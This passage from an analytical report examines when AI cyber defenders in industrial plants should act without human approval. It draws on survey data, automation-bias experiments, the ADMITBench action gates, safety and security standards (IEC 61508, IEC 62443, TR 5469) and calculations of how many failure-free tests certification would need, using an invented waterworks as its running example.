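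If Darktrace is right, the misunderstanding matters in an emergency. A manager who believes the plant is in approval mode expects one click to end the vendor's session, when in fact the plant is in advisory mode and an analyst has to end it by hand.

The table shows what people believe their AI may do, not how much they trust it. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) looks at front-line doubts more directly, through a small survey of 18 people who produce threat intelligence, the information about attackers that organisations compile and share. They most often wanted AI for the tasks they found hardest, yet 16 of them questioned whether it could reliably filter raw logs, and 14 lacked confidence that it would share the intelligence correctly. Front-line staff can therefore want help with a task while distrusting the AI that provides it, and a consultative mode suits both attitudes.

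Nunes points out in *Exploiting User-Centred Design to Secure Industrial Control Systems* that people who operate control systems often have different expertise and priorities from network administrators. In Lee and Moray's terms, operators may have low confidence in their ability to recognise an intruder and high confidence in their ability to keep the process running. If so, they would accept an AI's alarms more readily than its commands. Security analysts who already use automated playbooks to close sessions have less reason to see an AI's commands as a big change.

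No survey appears to have tested this by questioning both groups at the same plants. Takepoint asked respondents for their job title and department, so its data might allow a rough comparison, but the announced results combine all respondents' answers.

Data-centre operators, who like plant operators look after equipment that must not stop, became more sceptical as they learned more about AI. According to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, the Uptime Institute, an advisory organisation for data centres, asked them whether they would trust a trained AI to run their operations. The share who said no rose from 24% in 2022 to 42% in 2024. The question was about running the facility rather than defending it, and chatbots arrived in the same period, so their errors may have influenced the answers. But the trend counts against the idea that operators only need time to get used to AI.

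### Whether explanations, trials and control over settings help

In the Darktrace survey, 92% of security professionals said they must understand how a defensive tool makes decisions before they can trust it, and 74% said they were limiting its autonomy until explanations improved. Yet 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs. Perhaps they understand a tool well enough to take its advice but not well enough to let it decide. They may also cite poor explanations because that is an acceptable answer in a survey, when their real worry is who gets blamed for a shutdown.

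Explanations change what people accept from AI. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) combined a survey of 248 people with 24 interviews to study how analysts in security operations centres respond to AI explanations. Participants were willing to accept even less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. An explanation can therefore increase trust without helping people judge when the AI is right. A fluent but mistaken account of why the vendor's login looks hostile could persuade an operator to cut off a repair.

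The explanation given for a plant alarm may be wrong. A typical detector does not identify the component that an attacker manipulated, so attribution methods score each input by how much it contributed to the alarm, to show the operator which sensor or valve to check. Fung, Zeng and Bauer examined how well these methods work in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*. According to their 2024 poster summarising the work, they generated more than 200 attacks in a chemical-plant simulator and tested eight methods on several kinds of detector. The methods could perform well, depending on the attack, and a combination of them did better than any single one. They did worse early in an attack and on two-position actuators, such as a pump that is either on or off. An operator who has to approve a response early in an attack would therefore get a less reliable explanation.

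Practitioners support trial periods, but there is little evidence that they change trust. Fung and colleagues recommend pilot projects based on interviews, but did not test them. In Muir and Moray's experiments, trust changed little with experience, with a few exceptions. Malik's account is more encouraging, since the AI gained authority over time, going from 12 categories of incident to 47 within six months. But a cloud network with thousands of incidents a day provides constant evidence of performance. A three-month pilot at a waterworks may contain no attacks, so the owner would have to stage some. Staff would still learn during the quiet months how often the AI is wrong about ordinary work and what information it lacks.

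Experimental evidence from a very different task supports giving people some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to use an imperfect algorithm. Many more chose it when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. The equivalent in a plant would be letting operators choose which devices the AI may act on, or suspend its authority during a repair. Hahn (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, goes further by involving security analysts in building AI tools, which the developers then refine using the analysts' feedback.

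However, adjusting a forecast is safer than adjusting a plant's defences. Operators who can suspend the AI during a repair may forget to restore its authority afterwards, and a week of false alarms may lead them to switch off responses that were working well. A plant can check for this by recording who changes each setting, when, and after what kind of alert.

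## Does a human in the loop catch the AI's mistakes?

The consultative modes that most security teams use are safer than autonomy only if the person who approves a response notices when the AI is wrong. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the usual reason for expecting this: a human and an AI working together fail only when both miss the same hazard. If the AI misses 40% of hazards and the person misses 20%, both miss

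0.4 × 0.2 = 8%.

Even a weak AI would then cut the person's failures by more than half. But the multiplication is valid only if the two make their mistakes independently, and a reviewer who reads the AI's recommendation first may not. What matters is how often the person fails in the cases where the AI has already failed. If wrong advice raises the person's failure rate from 20% to 55%, the pair fails in

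0.4 × 0.55 = 22%

of cases. That is worse than the person alone, even before counting good advice that the person rejects.

### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from it in a review of earlier research. An analyst at the waterworks makes an error of commission by following bad advice, for example by ending the vendor's session even though the shift log mentions a failing pump. An analyst who overlooks an intruder because the AI raised no alert makes an error of omission.

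Consultative modes protect mainly against wrong actions, because the AI asks for a decision only when it proposes a response. If it dismisses an alert as harmless, there is nothing to approve, and a human may never look at the alert. In a benchmark described in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), AI triage missed 40.4% of attacks, and the misses were strongly associated with incomplete evidence. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than hallucination (invented information), and feared that a trusted model would dismiss real attacks as harmless.

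The bias is worse when correcting the AI takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra work. In approval mode, accepting a recommendation may take one click, while refusing it may require a phone call and a written reason.

Complacency means monitoring a system less because it usually works. An analyst who has checked 200 sound recommendations has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one, and may approve it without opening the evidence. Alarm fatigue instead comes from too many false alarms, which lead people to ignore new ones or rush through them. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that many organisations leave nearly half of their security alerts uninvestigated. A tired reviewer in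 approval mode might leave a real attack in the queue or approve everything to clear it.

If approvals are a formality, the AI's real level of autonomy is higher than the plant's policy states, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes. This can be more dangerous than bounded autonomy, because a plant in approval mode may let the AI propose anything, including a controller reset, and rely on a person to stop the bad ones.

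### Harder decisions with less practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave operators the rest, which tends to include the unusual and difficult cases. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Automation removes the practice people need to monitor a process and take control of it. Manual skill fades without use. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, so someone who only watches learns less and needs time to work out what is happening before taking over. Even a motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person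 cannot properly check those decisions in real time.

Bainbridge wrote about process operators, but the argument also fits security analysts. If an AI closes the routine alerts, junior analysts no longer trace hundreds of harmless logins, which is how their senior colleagues learned to recognise them. This loss of skill could go unnoticed for years because the first people to supervise the AI will have learned their skills without it.

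Short experiments on learning give mixed results. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, found a learning effect when people moved from working with a language model to working alone. *Trusting the Tool* cites other research in which people given fluent assistance felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least. Neither measures how professionals' skills change over several years.

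There is more evidence about what happens when automation fails. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the automation did more within one of the four stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model, or extended to a later stage. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if an outcome rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls every time and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

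| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |

More automation helped people with ordinary work but left them less able to cope when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. An AI in advisory mode selects an action as soon as it recommends a response, even though a person still makes every decision. A console that showed only the evidence and the probability of an intrusion would be limited to analysing information.

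In the failures covered by the meta-analysis, the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, which is a different problem from bad advice that looks like good advice. Jamieson and Skraaning also object, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that only four of the 18 experiments included people other than students. One of the four tested air traffic controllers and found no consistent effect on any outcome. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scope simulator with four levels of automated procedures and became more aware of the situation as automation increased.

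The meta-analysis may therefore not apply to skilled operators running their own plant. But approving a cyber response is unfamiliar work for a process operator, who in that respect may have more in common with the students.

### When the advice is wrong

In a 2026 survey by ISC2, a professional body for cybersecurity staff, 89% of respondents had seen AI recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams*. The figure doesn't show what share of recommendations were wrong or whether a person had reviewed them.

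*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. The 27 participants rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
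|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating in about 55% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. However, the study compared these cases with ones where the suggestion was correct, rather than ones with no suggestion, so part of the difference in accuracy comes from good advice helping the radiologists.

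Wrong advice did much less harm in two experiments that recorded people's own judgement first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate after wrong advice must have been higher. These effects may also have been smaller than in the mammogram experiment because the tasks differed.

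Experts seem less likely to follow an AI's mistakes when the task is part of their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four without it, experts did tasks that matched their work, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. After adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI, it found that the cadets' odds of following a wrong recommendation on easy cases were about 60% lower than the public's.

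Experiments on security work have mostly tested non-experts. Tariq and colleagues asked 24 people with a background in computer science to classify network traffic, first alone and then with GPT-4. The participants missed fewer intrusions with its help, but made more errors when it was confident and wrong. Each person judged only four samples, always in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes another experiment with similar results. People with AI support did better at routine tasks such as spotting phishing, but sometimes followed incorrect suggestions when choosing defences against complex threats.

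Professionals in a working security centre were more independent and did not treat approval as a formality. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied how six experienced analysts at a large university used an AI that investigated alerts and drafted reports. The AI could read data but not change anything. Across 108 alerts, the analysts kept at least some of its text in 91% of cases, its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. They often filed its investigation almost unchanged and deleted only the recommendation.

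But the analysts nearly always corrected the AI towards less action, removing the recommended action from 34 reports and never adding one. They accepted all 38 of the AI's verdicts that an alert was harmless. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so an attack that both the AI and the analyst missed would not appear in the results. The study suggests that experienced reviewers can stop unnecessary responses, but it provides no evidence that they find attacks the AI has dismissed.

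No published experiment seems to have given control-room operators deliberately wrong advice about a cyberattack, so the size of the effect in a plant is unknown.

### A correct diagnosis with an unsafe action

An AI can diagnose a problem correctly and still recommend a harmful response. A reviewer may find this mistake especially hard to catch, because confirming the diagnosis makes the recommendation look more reliable.

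*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for judging a language model's diagnosis separately from the action it recommends. The framework covers advice about process faults, not cyberattacks, but the reasoning carries over. In one example, a model correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a heat-producing chemical reactor. The action it recommends may still break a procedure, rely on a suspect flow reading, exceed the model's authority or come too late to keep the reactor within its limits.

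ADMITBench converts each answer into a structured record of the proposed action, how to undo it, the diagnosis, the evidence and the checks already made. It then tests the record against a profile of the plant, and the record must pass five gates. The table applies these gates to an invented case in which an AI at the waterworks has correctly concluded that an intruder altered the dosing program, and recommends reloading the PLC from a backup at once.

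| Gate | What it checks | How the reload could fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the plant profile | It does not identify which backup to load |
| T1 | The evidence is valid and matches the state of the plant | The chlorine reading is 20 minutes old |
| T2 | The record addresses the relevant hazard | It covers the intruder but not the risk of a wrong dose |
| T3 | Authority, procedure and reversibility allow the action | The procedure requires manual dosing before any reload |
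| T4 | The physical consequences are acceptable over a set period | Dosing stops for six minutes and untreated water leaves the plant |

A record that fails any gate gets no overall score, so a persuasive explanation cannot compensate for a dangerous action. Fixed rules and process models, not another language model, determine whether a record passes. Two further levels rank the acceptable actions by usefulness and keep an audit trail. Holding, verifying and escalating count as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the AI lacks authority. One test case, for a distillation column, requires the model to escalate instead of acting.

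The August 2026 release contains no results for any AI model. Misra and colleagues list measuring the gap between correct diagnoses and acceptable actions as future work, so the framework explains how the mistake arises but not how often it happens. It has only two plant profiles, a reactor and a distillation column, both from the same project. An inaccurate or incomplete profile can also lead to a wrong verdict. For example, if engineers forget to include the manual-dosing procedure, the reload passes T3.

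A plant may need a security analyst to review the AI's evidence of tampering and an operator to review its answer on how a reload would affect the water. If only one of them approves the answer, half of the decision could go unreviewed.

### When an attacker controls the screen

The human reviewer may be working from false information. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the Siemens controllers of uranium centrifuges in Iran. It altered the speed of the centrifuges and gradually damaged them while replaying normal readings to the operators, so their screens showed a stable process (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025, *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*).

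An intruder at the waterworks could do the same by raising the chlorine dose and replaying yesterday's readings. Suppose the AI analyses network traffic, notices unusual commands to the dosing PLC and recommends blocking them. The operator checks the chlorine level, sees a normal value and rejects the recommendation. Without the review, the AI would have stopped the attack. The intruder has increased m, the decision rule's term for the chance that a reviewer rejects a real alert.

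If the AI relies on the same false readings as the operator, both will conclude that nothing is wrong. Digital signatures can show that a reading came from a particular sensor and that nobody changed it on the way, but Malikussaid and Sutiyo point out that a compromised sensor can sign false data. Someone has to check the readings against a source the intruder does not control, such as a gauge on the pipe, a water sample or a separate safety sensor.

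Attackers can also prevent the reviewer from acting. During the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, operators were locked out of their systems and watched the attackers use the cursor to open circuit breakers. More than 230,000 customers lost power. The attackers also flooded telecommunication systems. If a plant's approval procedure depends on a phone call, the same tactic could block the call, and an AI in approval mode could then do nothing because no approval could arrive.

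### What makes a review effective

The main counterargument is that people have information the AI lacks. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, the AI labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which looked suspicious in isolation, but the analysts knew that students on a university network often set up such tunnels. At the waterworks, the phone call about the pump provides similar context, but it helps only if the person approving the response has heard about it.

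Reviewers also need time. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made experts' errors from adopting wrong advice larger, but not more frequent. An operator who has two minutes to approve a controller reset while handling a process alarm may do neither job well.

Independent information matters more than a longer explanation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. The university analysts hardly used their AI until it attached screenshots of the original sources, which they could check at a glance. But a screenshot of a falsified operator display contains the same false information, and the AI can leave out evidence against its conclusion.

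Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. The console at the waterworks could first show the login record and the shift log, ask the operator for a judgement, and then display the recommendation. Separating the first judgement from its review also helps when the reviewer is an AI. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that when an AI rechecked its work within the same reasoning context, it could introduce new errors. A redesigned system had to commit to an explanation, which was then examined in a separate context under stricter standards of evidence, and the share of missed attacks fell to 3.1%.

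A reviewer must be able to do more than click "approve". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of air traffic controllers, who can accept a recommendation, override it, modify it, consult a pilot or supervisor, or switch off part of the AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds the authority to pause the system and roll back its actions. The night operator at the waterworks would need permission to use these powers without first waking a manager, and confidence that they will not be punished for a reasonable refusal if the alert turns out to be real.

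Human reviewers need a manageable number of requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the system down or adding staff when the queue exceeds it. Slowing down suits routine work better than the response to a fast attack, so a plant would need spare reviewers or fewer requests. Filtering can help people handle a high volume. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. When a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, participants whose system prioritised alarms made fewer errors than those without it. In two scenarios with few alarms, prioritisation made no significant difference to errors.

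Reviewers need practice catching an AI's mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students, found that students who were warned adopted less of an AI's bias. A plant can go further by mixing false recommendations in with the real ones and blocking any resulting command before it reaches the equipment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends running such tests and recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. A low rejection rate alone does not prove that reviewers are missing mistakes, since the AI may be right.

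The tests can also estimate r, the share of false alarms that a reviewer catches, but the estimate is very uncertain when the tests include few false alarms. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 has an observed rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. The plant should also include simulated attacks, because staff could otherwise score perfectly by rejecting every alert. It can also keep some alerts for people to investigate without AI, so that analysts still know how to do the work they are supposed to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a similar practice for decisions in general.

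## Why is certification named as the condition for autonomy?

If an AI acts without a reviewer, the plant's owner needs evidence beforehand that it will not do serious harm. Safety engineers usually get such evidence through certification, a formal finding by an independent body that a product or process meets a stated standard. But the standards for AI in safety-related work are unfinished, and a cyber defender built with machine learning is hard to certify because its software changes often and attackers look for its mistakes.

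### What the 2025 guidance recommends

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance on AI in OT that gives three examples of regulatory problems. International standards for AI mostly suit office IT rather than OT. AI decisions can be hard to trace or explain, which complicates audits. AI may also fall short of the strict safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. In a separate passage, the agencies advise limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop.

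Certification as a condition for autonomy is an inference from the two passages, which suggest that a person has to provide the missing assurance until an AI meets the safety standards. The agencies do not promise that a certified AI may act alone. They also mention latency, since an AI may be too slow for control that has to happen within a fixed time, though this concern applies mainly to AI that runs the process.

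The advice covers AI in OT generally, but the agencies are especially cautious about AI that directly influences control, where a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They list autonomous defence among the uses of AI on business networks and do not object to it there. On a literal reading, an AI may isolate an office computer without approval but needs a person's approval to block commands to a PLC. Ending the dosing vendor's session falls between these cases, because the AI acts on a remote-access server but cuts off someone who is working on a controller. The NSA, the US intelligence agency that co-wrote the guidance, summarises the advice as keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions (NSA, 2025), which might not include ending most vendor sessions.

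The guidance is voluntary and leaves existing legal duties unchanged. Companies that sell AI for OT security, including Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it. The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

### What a safety certificate requires

Functional safety is the protection of people, equipment and surroundings that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide by the consultancy Gofore, independent organisations such as Germany's TÜVs often assess products against the standard, a process sometimes called safety certification.

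Engineers identify the hazards and estimate how often each would cause harm without protection. They then decide how much a safety function must reduce that risk, which determines its safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function is allowed to fail on fewer than 1 in 10 of the occasions when it has to act. The limit is 1 in 100 for SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 for SIL 3 and 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4. Functions that work continuously have limits on failures per hour instead.

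Suppose that without protection the waterworks would release a dangerous chlorine overdose once every 20 years, and its owner can tolerate one every 10,000 years. The safety function that closes the chlorine valve must then fail in no more than 1 in 500 demands, which falls within the SIL 2 range.

Failure probabilities suit hardware, which wears out at random. Software fails because someone made a mistake in its specification or code, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 therefore also prescribes how to develop software. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, summarises a draft of the software part. Developers must specify each safety function, work through defined phases and use techniques that become stricter as the required reliability rises. The standard also covers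 later modifications and developers' tools.

An assessor expects to trace each requirement through the design and code to a test. For example, the chlorine valve might have to close within two seconds of a high reading, and an engineer can point to the code that closes it and the test that confirms the timing. If someone changes the program, the team works out which requirements the change could affect and repeats the tests for them.

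A learned policy breaks this chain. Suppose the waterworks requires that its AI never end a session during a program transfer. Developers can penalise that mistake in training, but no line of code will contain the requirement. ISO and IEC explained the difficulty in TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Training data takes the place of a specification, so an assessor has no individual statements to trace. Testers can't check one safeguard separately, because examples that teach one behaviour may alter others. Most software that learns from data also lacks the structure that helps testers choose cases for ordinary software.

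Researchers are working on substitutes. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) builds on AMLAS, a method for developing an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a component is safe. Under AMLAS, this argument is meaningful only for a particular system in its operating context. A supplier could not write one assurance case for every waterworks, because an action that is harmless at one site might stop production at another.

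### How the safety standards treat AI

According to TR 5469, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI in 2024, and some explicitly prohibited it. The report proposes three classes of AI technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. Deep neural networks usually belong to Class II or III.

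The requirements also depend on how a plant uses the AI. The table shows the report's usage levels with invented examples from the waterworks.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automatic decisions | Closes the chlorine valve during an overdose |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | Checks whether the chlorine sensor is healthy |
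| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop a safety-related system | Helps write the valve's program |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | Isolates an operator station, so that the safety system has to step in more often |
| D | Unable to affect the safety function because of separation | Analyses exported data and has no route for commands |

At level D, existing standards are sufficient for all three classes, and the AI may keep learning while it runs. At the other levels, the AI may learn only during development, and Class III has no accepted route to certification. An AI that only reads exported data could therefore fall under level D, but the same AI could move to level C once the owner lets it isolate machines in the control network. If its policy is a Class III neural network, it would face few obstacles before that change and have no known way of being shown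 to be safe after it. This is a technical reason for treating consultative and autonomous modes differently, although the boundary is imperfect because an operator may follow bad advice.

A manufacturer that wants a safety certificate for a Class II defender can't yet work from a finished set of rules. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on part 1 of its replacement closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft of part 1 covers Class I, and it covers Class II in combination with a new set of specifications, TS 22440, as BSI explains. The first part of TS 22440 contains the requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The third part, which has examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed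 in April 2026, as the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows.

Even the new edition of IEC 61508 will fit a defensive AI poorly, because the standard applies to functions that bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there, while a defensive AI is meant to stop intruders. The draft requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but refers them to the IEC 62443 standards for security requirements. It may therefore be more useful to ask whether a defensive AI's actions could interfere with functions that need a SIL than to ask which SIL the AI has.

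### What a security certificate covers

Certification bodies can use IEC 62443 to assess a supplier's development process, a component such as a firewall or PLC, or a complete control system. The standard's four security levels depend on the attacker's means. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 covers attackers with sophisticated methods and extensive resources. Unlike a SIL, a security level has no numerical failure target.

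Under IEC 62443, security measures must leave a plant's essential functions intact unless a risk assessment supports an exception. These functions are the safety system's protection, control of the process, and the operator's ability to see and operate the process. For example, a security measure must not lock accounts that essential functions depend on, even temporarily, and these functions must continue if the network boundary closes.

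A plant can apply this rule to each response action without first certifying the AI. Ending the vendor's session usually passes, because the dosing pumps run without the vendor. Disabling the night operator's account fails. Isolating an operator station may pass if a second station shows the same readings, but isolating the only station fails unless a risk assessment justifies the loss of view.

A security certificate for the AI itself would leave a large gap. TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. The usual security standards, including IEC 62443, cover input that breaks the software, for example by overflowing its memory. Following them is not enough to prevent the second kind, which leads a correctly running model to a wrong answer. A certified AI defender could therefore have no known software flaws and still mistake an intruder's data theft for a nightly backup.

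### How many failure-free tests would be enough?

If nobody can trace how software reaches its decisions, more of the evidence has to come from testing. Suppose an AI fails with probability p on each demand, and that the demands are independent. The chance that it handles n demands in a row correctly is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who wants 95% confidence that p is below a certain limit needs a long run of successes. It must be so long that an AI exactly at the limit would manage it no more than 5% of the time. This requires

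n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

The table gives the result at each SIL's limit. The last column uses the waterworks' invented rate of one hostile event every ten days, which is probably high for a real plant.

| Failure probability below | Limit for | Failure-free demands needed | Time needed at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 29 | 10 months |
| 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 299 | 8 years |
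| 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | about 3,000 | 82 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | about 30,000 | 820 years |

A single failure raises the required run from 3,000 to about 4,740. Makers of conventional safety software rarely need such long runs, because their evidence comes mostly from traceable requirements and controlled development. An annex to IEC 61508, which IEC says the new edition revises, also covers software with a proven record of use, but a new defensive AI has no such record.

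Published experiments are far smaller. The KTH replica experiment ran 20 episodes per attacker, and even success in all 20 would show only that the failure probability was below about 14%. ADS-OT let through 3.3% of attacks, which is within the range for SIL 1, but a simulation is not enough to claim a SIL.

Simulators can produce enough trials quickly. One KTH training run contained 50,000 episodes, well over the 30,000 needed for the strictest limit. But 30,000 successes in a simulator are evidence about the plant only if the simulator resembles it. TR 5469 states the same assumption, that test data must be sufficiently similar to what the AI will meet in use. It also recommends testing rare but harmful events more often than they occur. For the waterworks, that would mean testing many more maintenance nights and emergencies than occur in an ordinary year.

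Mistaken responses need a separate test. The waterworks' AI examines 3,000 harmless events in about seven hours, so a limit of 1 mistake in 1,000 would still allow about ten a day. If the owner will accept one wrongly isolated operator station every ten years, the AI would have to run for about 30 years without such a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it meets that limit. A company with a hundred similar pumping stations could accumulate 30 station-years in less than four months. But the results would not be fully independent, because all the stations would run the same software. Four months also might not include the annual overhaul, when mistakes are most likely.

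### Why the evidence goes out of date

The calculation assumes that the AI stays the same. Retraining produces a different policy, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero. The supplier can repeat old tests on the new version, but retraining may improve behaviour in one situation and worsen it in another that the tests do not cover. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, describe the same problem in military systems, where platforms last for decades but AI models may need to change within days or hours. They propose demonstrating incremental certification between 2027 and 2029. If this let assessors re-examine only what had changed, it would help most with software whose parts they can check separately, which is difficult to do with a neural network.

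The owner could avoid retraining by freezing the model, but the plant would still change. TR 5469 describes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs no longer resemble the training data, as when new pumps alter the normal traffic. In concept drift, the correct response to the same input changes. For instance, if the waterworks signs a contract for overnight support, a vendor login at two in the morning becomes routine, but a frozen AI would still treat it as suspicious, and its certificate would describe how well it worked under the old contract.

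Attackers create a harder problem, because the calculation is also valid only if the tests represent future demands. Sensors fail regardless of how well the AI would handle the fault, but an intruder can search for a situation that the AI handles badly and create it repeatedly. If the AI fails in one in a million randomly chosen attacks, testers will probably never find the weakness, but the failure probability is close to 1 when an intruder has found it and exploits it.

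The intruder may not need access to the plant's AI to search for its weaknesses. TR 5469 notes that inputs designed to fool one model generally work on others with different designs, so an attacker could practise on a similar product. Testing against attackers that learn, as BAE Systems did, is better than replaying recorded attacks, but it still provides evidence only about the attackers in the test.

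### Is the gate too strict?

Plants already let firewalls and intrusion prevention systems block traffic without a SIL, and intrusion prevention systems also judge what looks hostile. If the waterworks' AI can only end sessions on the remote-access server, it seems inconsistent to demand a safety certificate for it and not for the firewall beside it. An engineer can read a firewall's rules and predict what they will block, whereas nobody can read the policy a learned agent uses to choose its actions. But this difference matters less when the agent has fewer actions to choose from. With one permitted action on one server, it can do little more harm than a badly written firewall rule. An agent that can also isolate hosts and reset controllers could do far more damage by choosing wrongly.

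A separate safety system limits the physical harm from a wrong choice. Safety engineers already use this reasoning for ordinary controls, which may not need a SIL if an independent safety function provides enough protection. But a safety function fails in a certain share of demands, so more demands mean more accidents. The chlorine function in the earlier example fails in 1 in 500 demands. With one demand every 20 years, an overdose gets through every 10,000 years. If the AI's mistakes disturb the dosing so often that the function has to act once a year, an overdose gets through every 500 years. The owner therefore needs an estimate of the AI's error rate even if the safety system works as designed. The safety system also doesn't prevent lost production.

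Waiting for certification also has drawbacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists defenders' need for reliability and their heavier bureaucracy among the arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers. An intruder doesn't need approval to use a new model. Under the earlier cost figures, a certification requirement that stopped the AI from ending a vendor's session on its own would cost the plant an average of 25,900 dollars for each alert with a 20% chance of being real.

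The people who make decisions in the meantime have no measured failure rate either. TR 5469 warns that human oversight may not reduce risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who has not noticed black ice takes over from an autonomous car because it seems to be driving too cautiously. A control-room operator could similarly override a correct response to an intrusion.

However, a person's mistake does not spread to other companies as the CrowdStrike fault did. In *SoK*, a review of AI security risks in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that a compromised model or update channel can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure. They also find that operators are adopting AI faster than assurance practices are maturing. A single waterworks cannot afford 3,000 realistic attack tests or check how an update would affect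 its neighbours. An independent body could test a product once for all its customers, and each plant could then assess the actions it wants to permit. This is a good argument for certification, even if a certificate does not guarantee protection against new attacks.

The case for requiring certification therefore depends on the action. It is strong for resetting controllers, isolating the only operator station or making the same change at many sites at once, but weak for extra logging or ending a vendor's session when no repair is under way. The guidance's phrase "active control" does not distinguish between these cases, so a plant that treated every response as active control would lose some useful protection.

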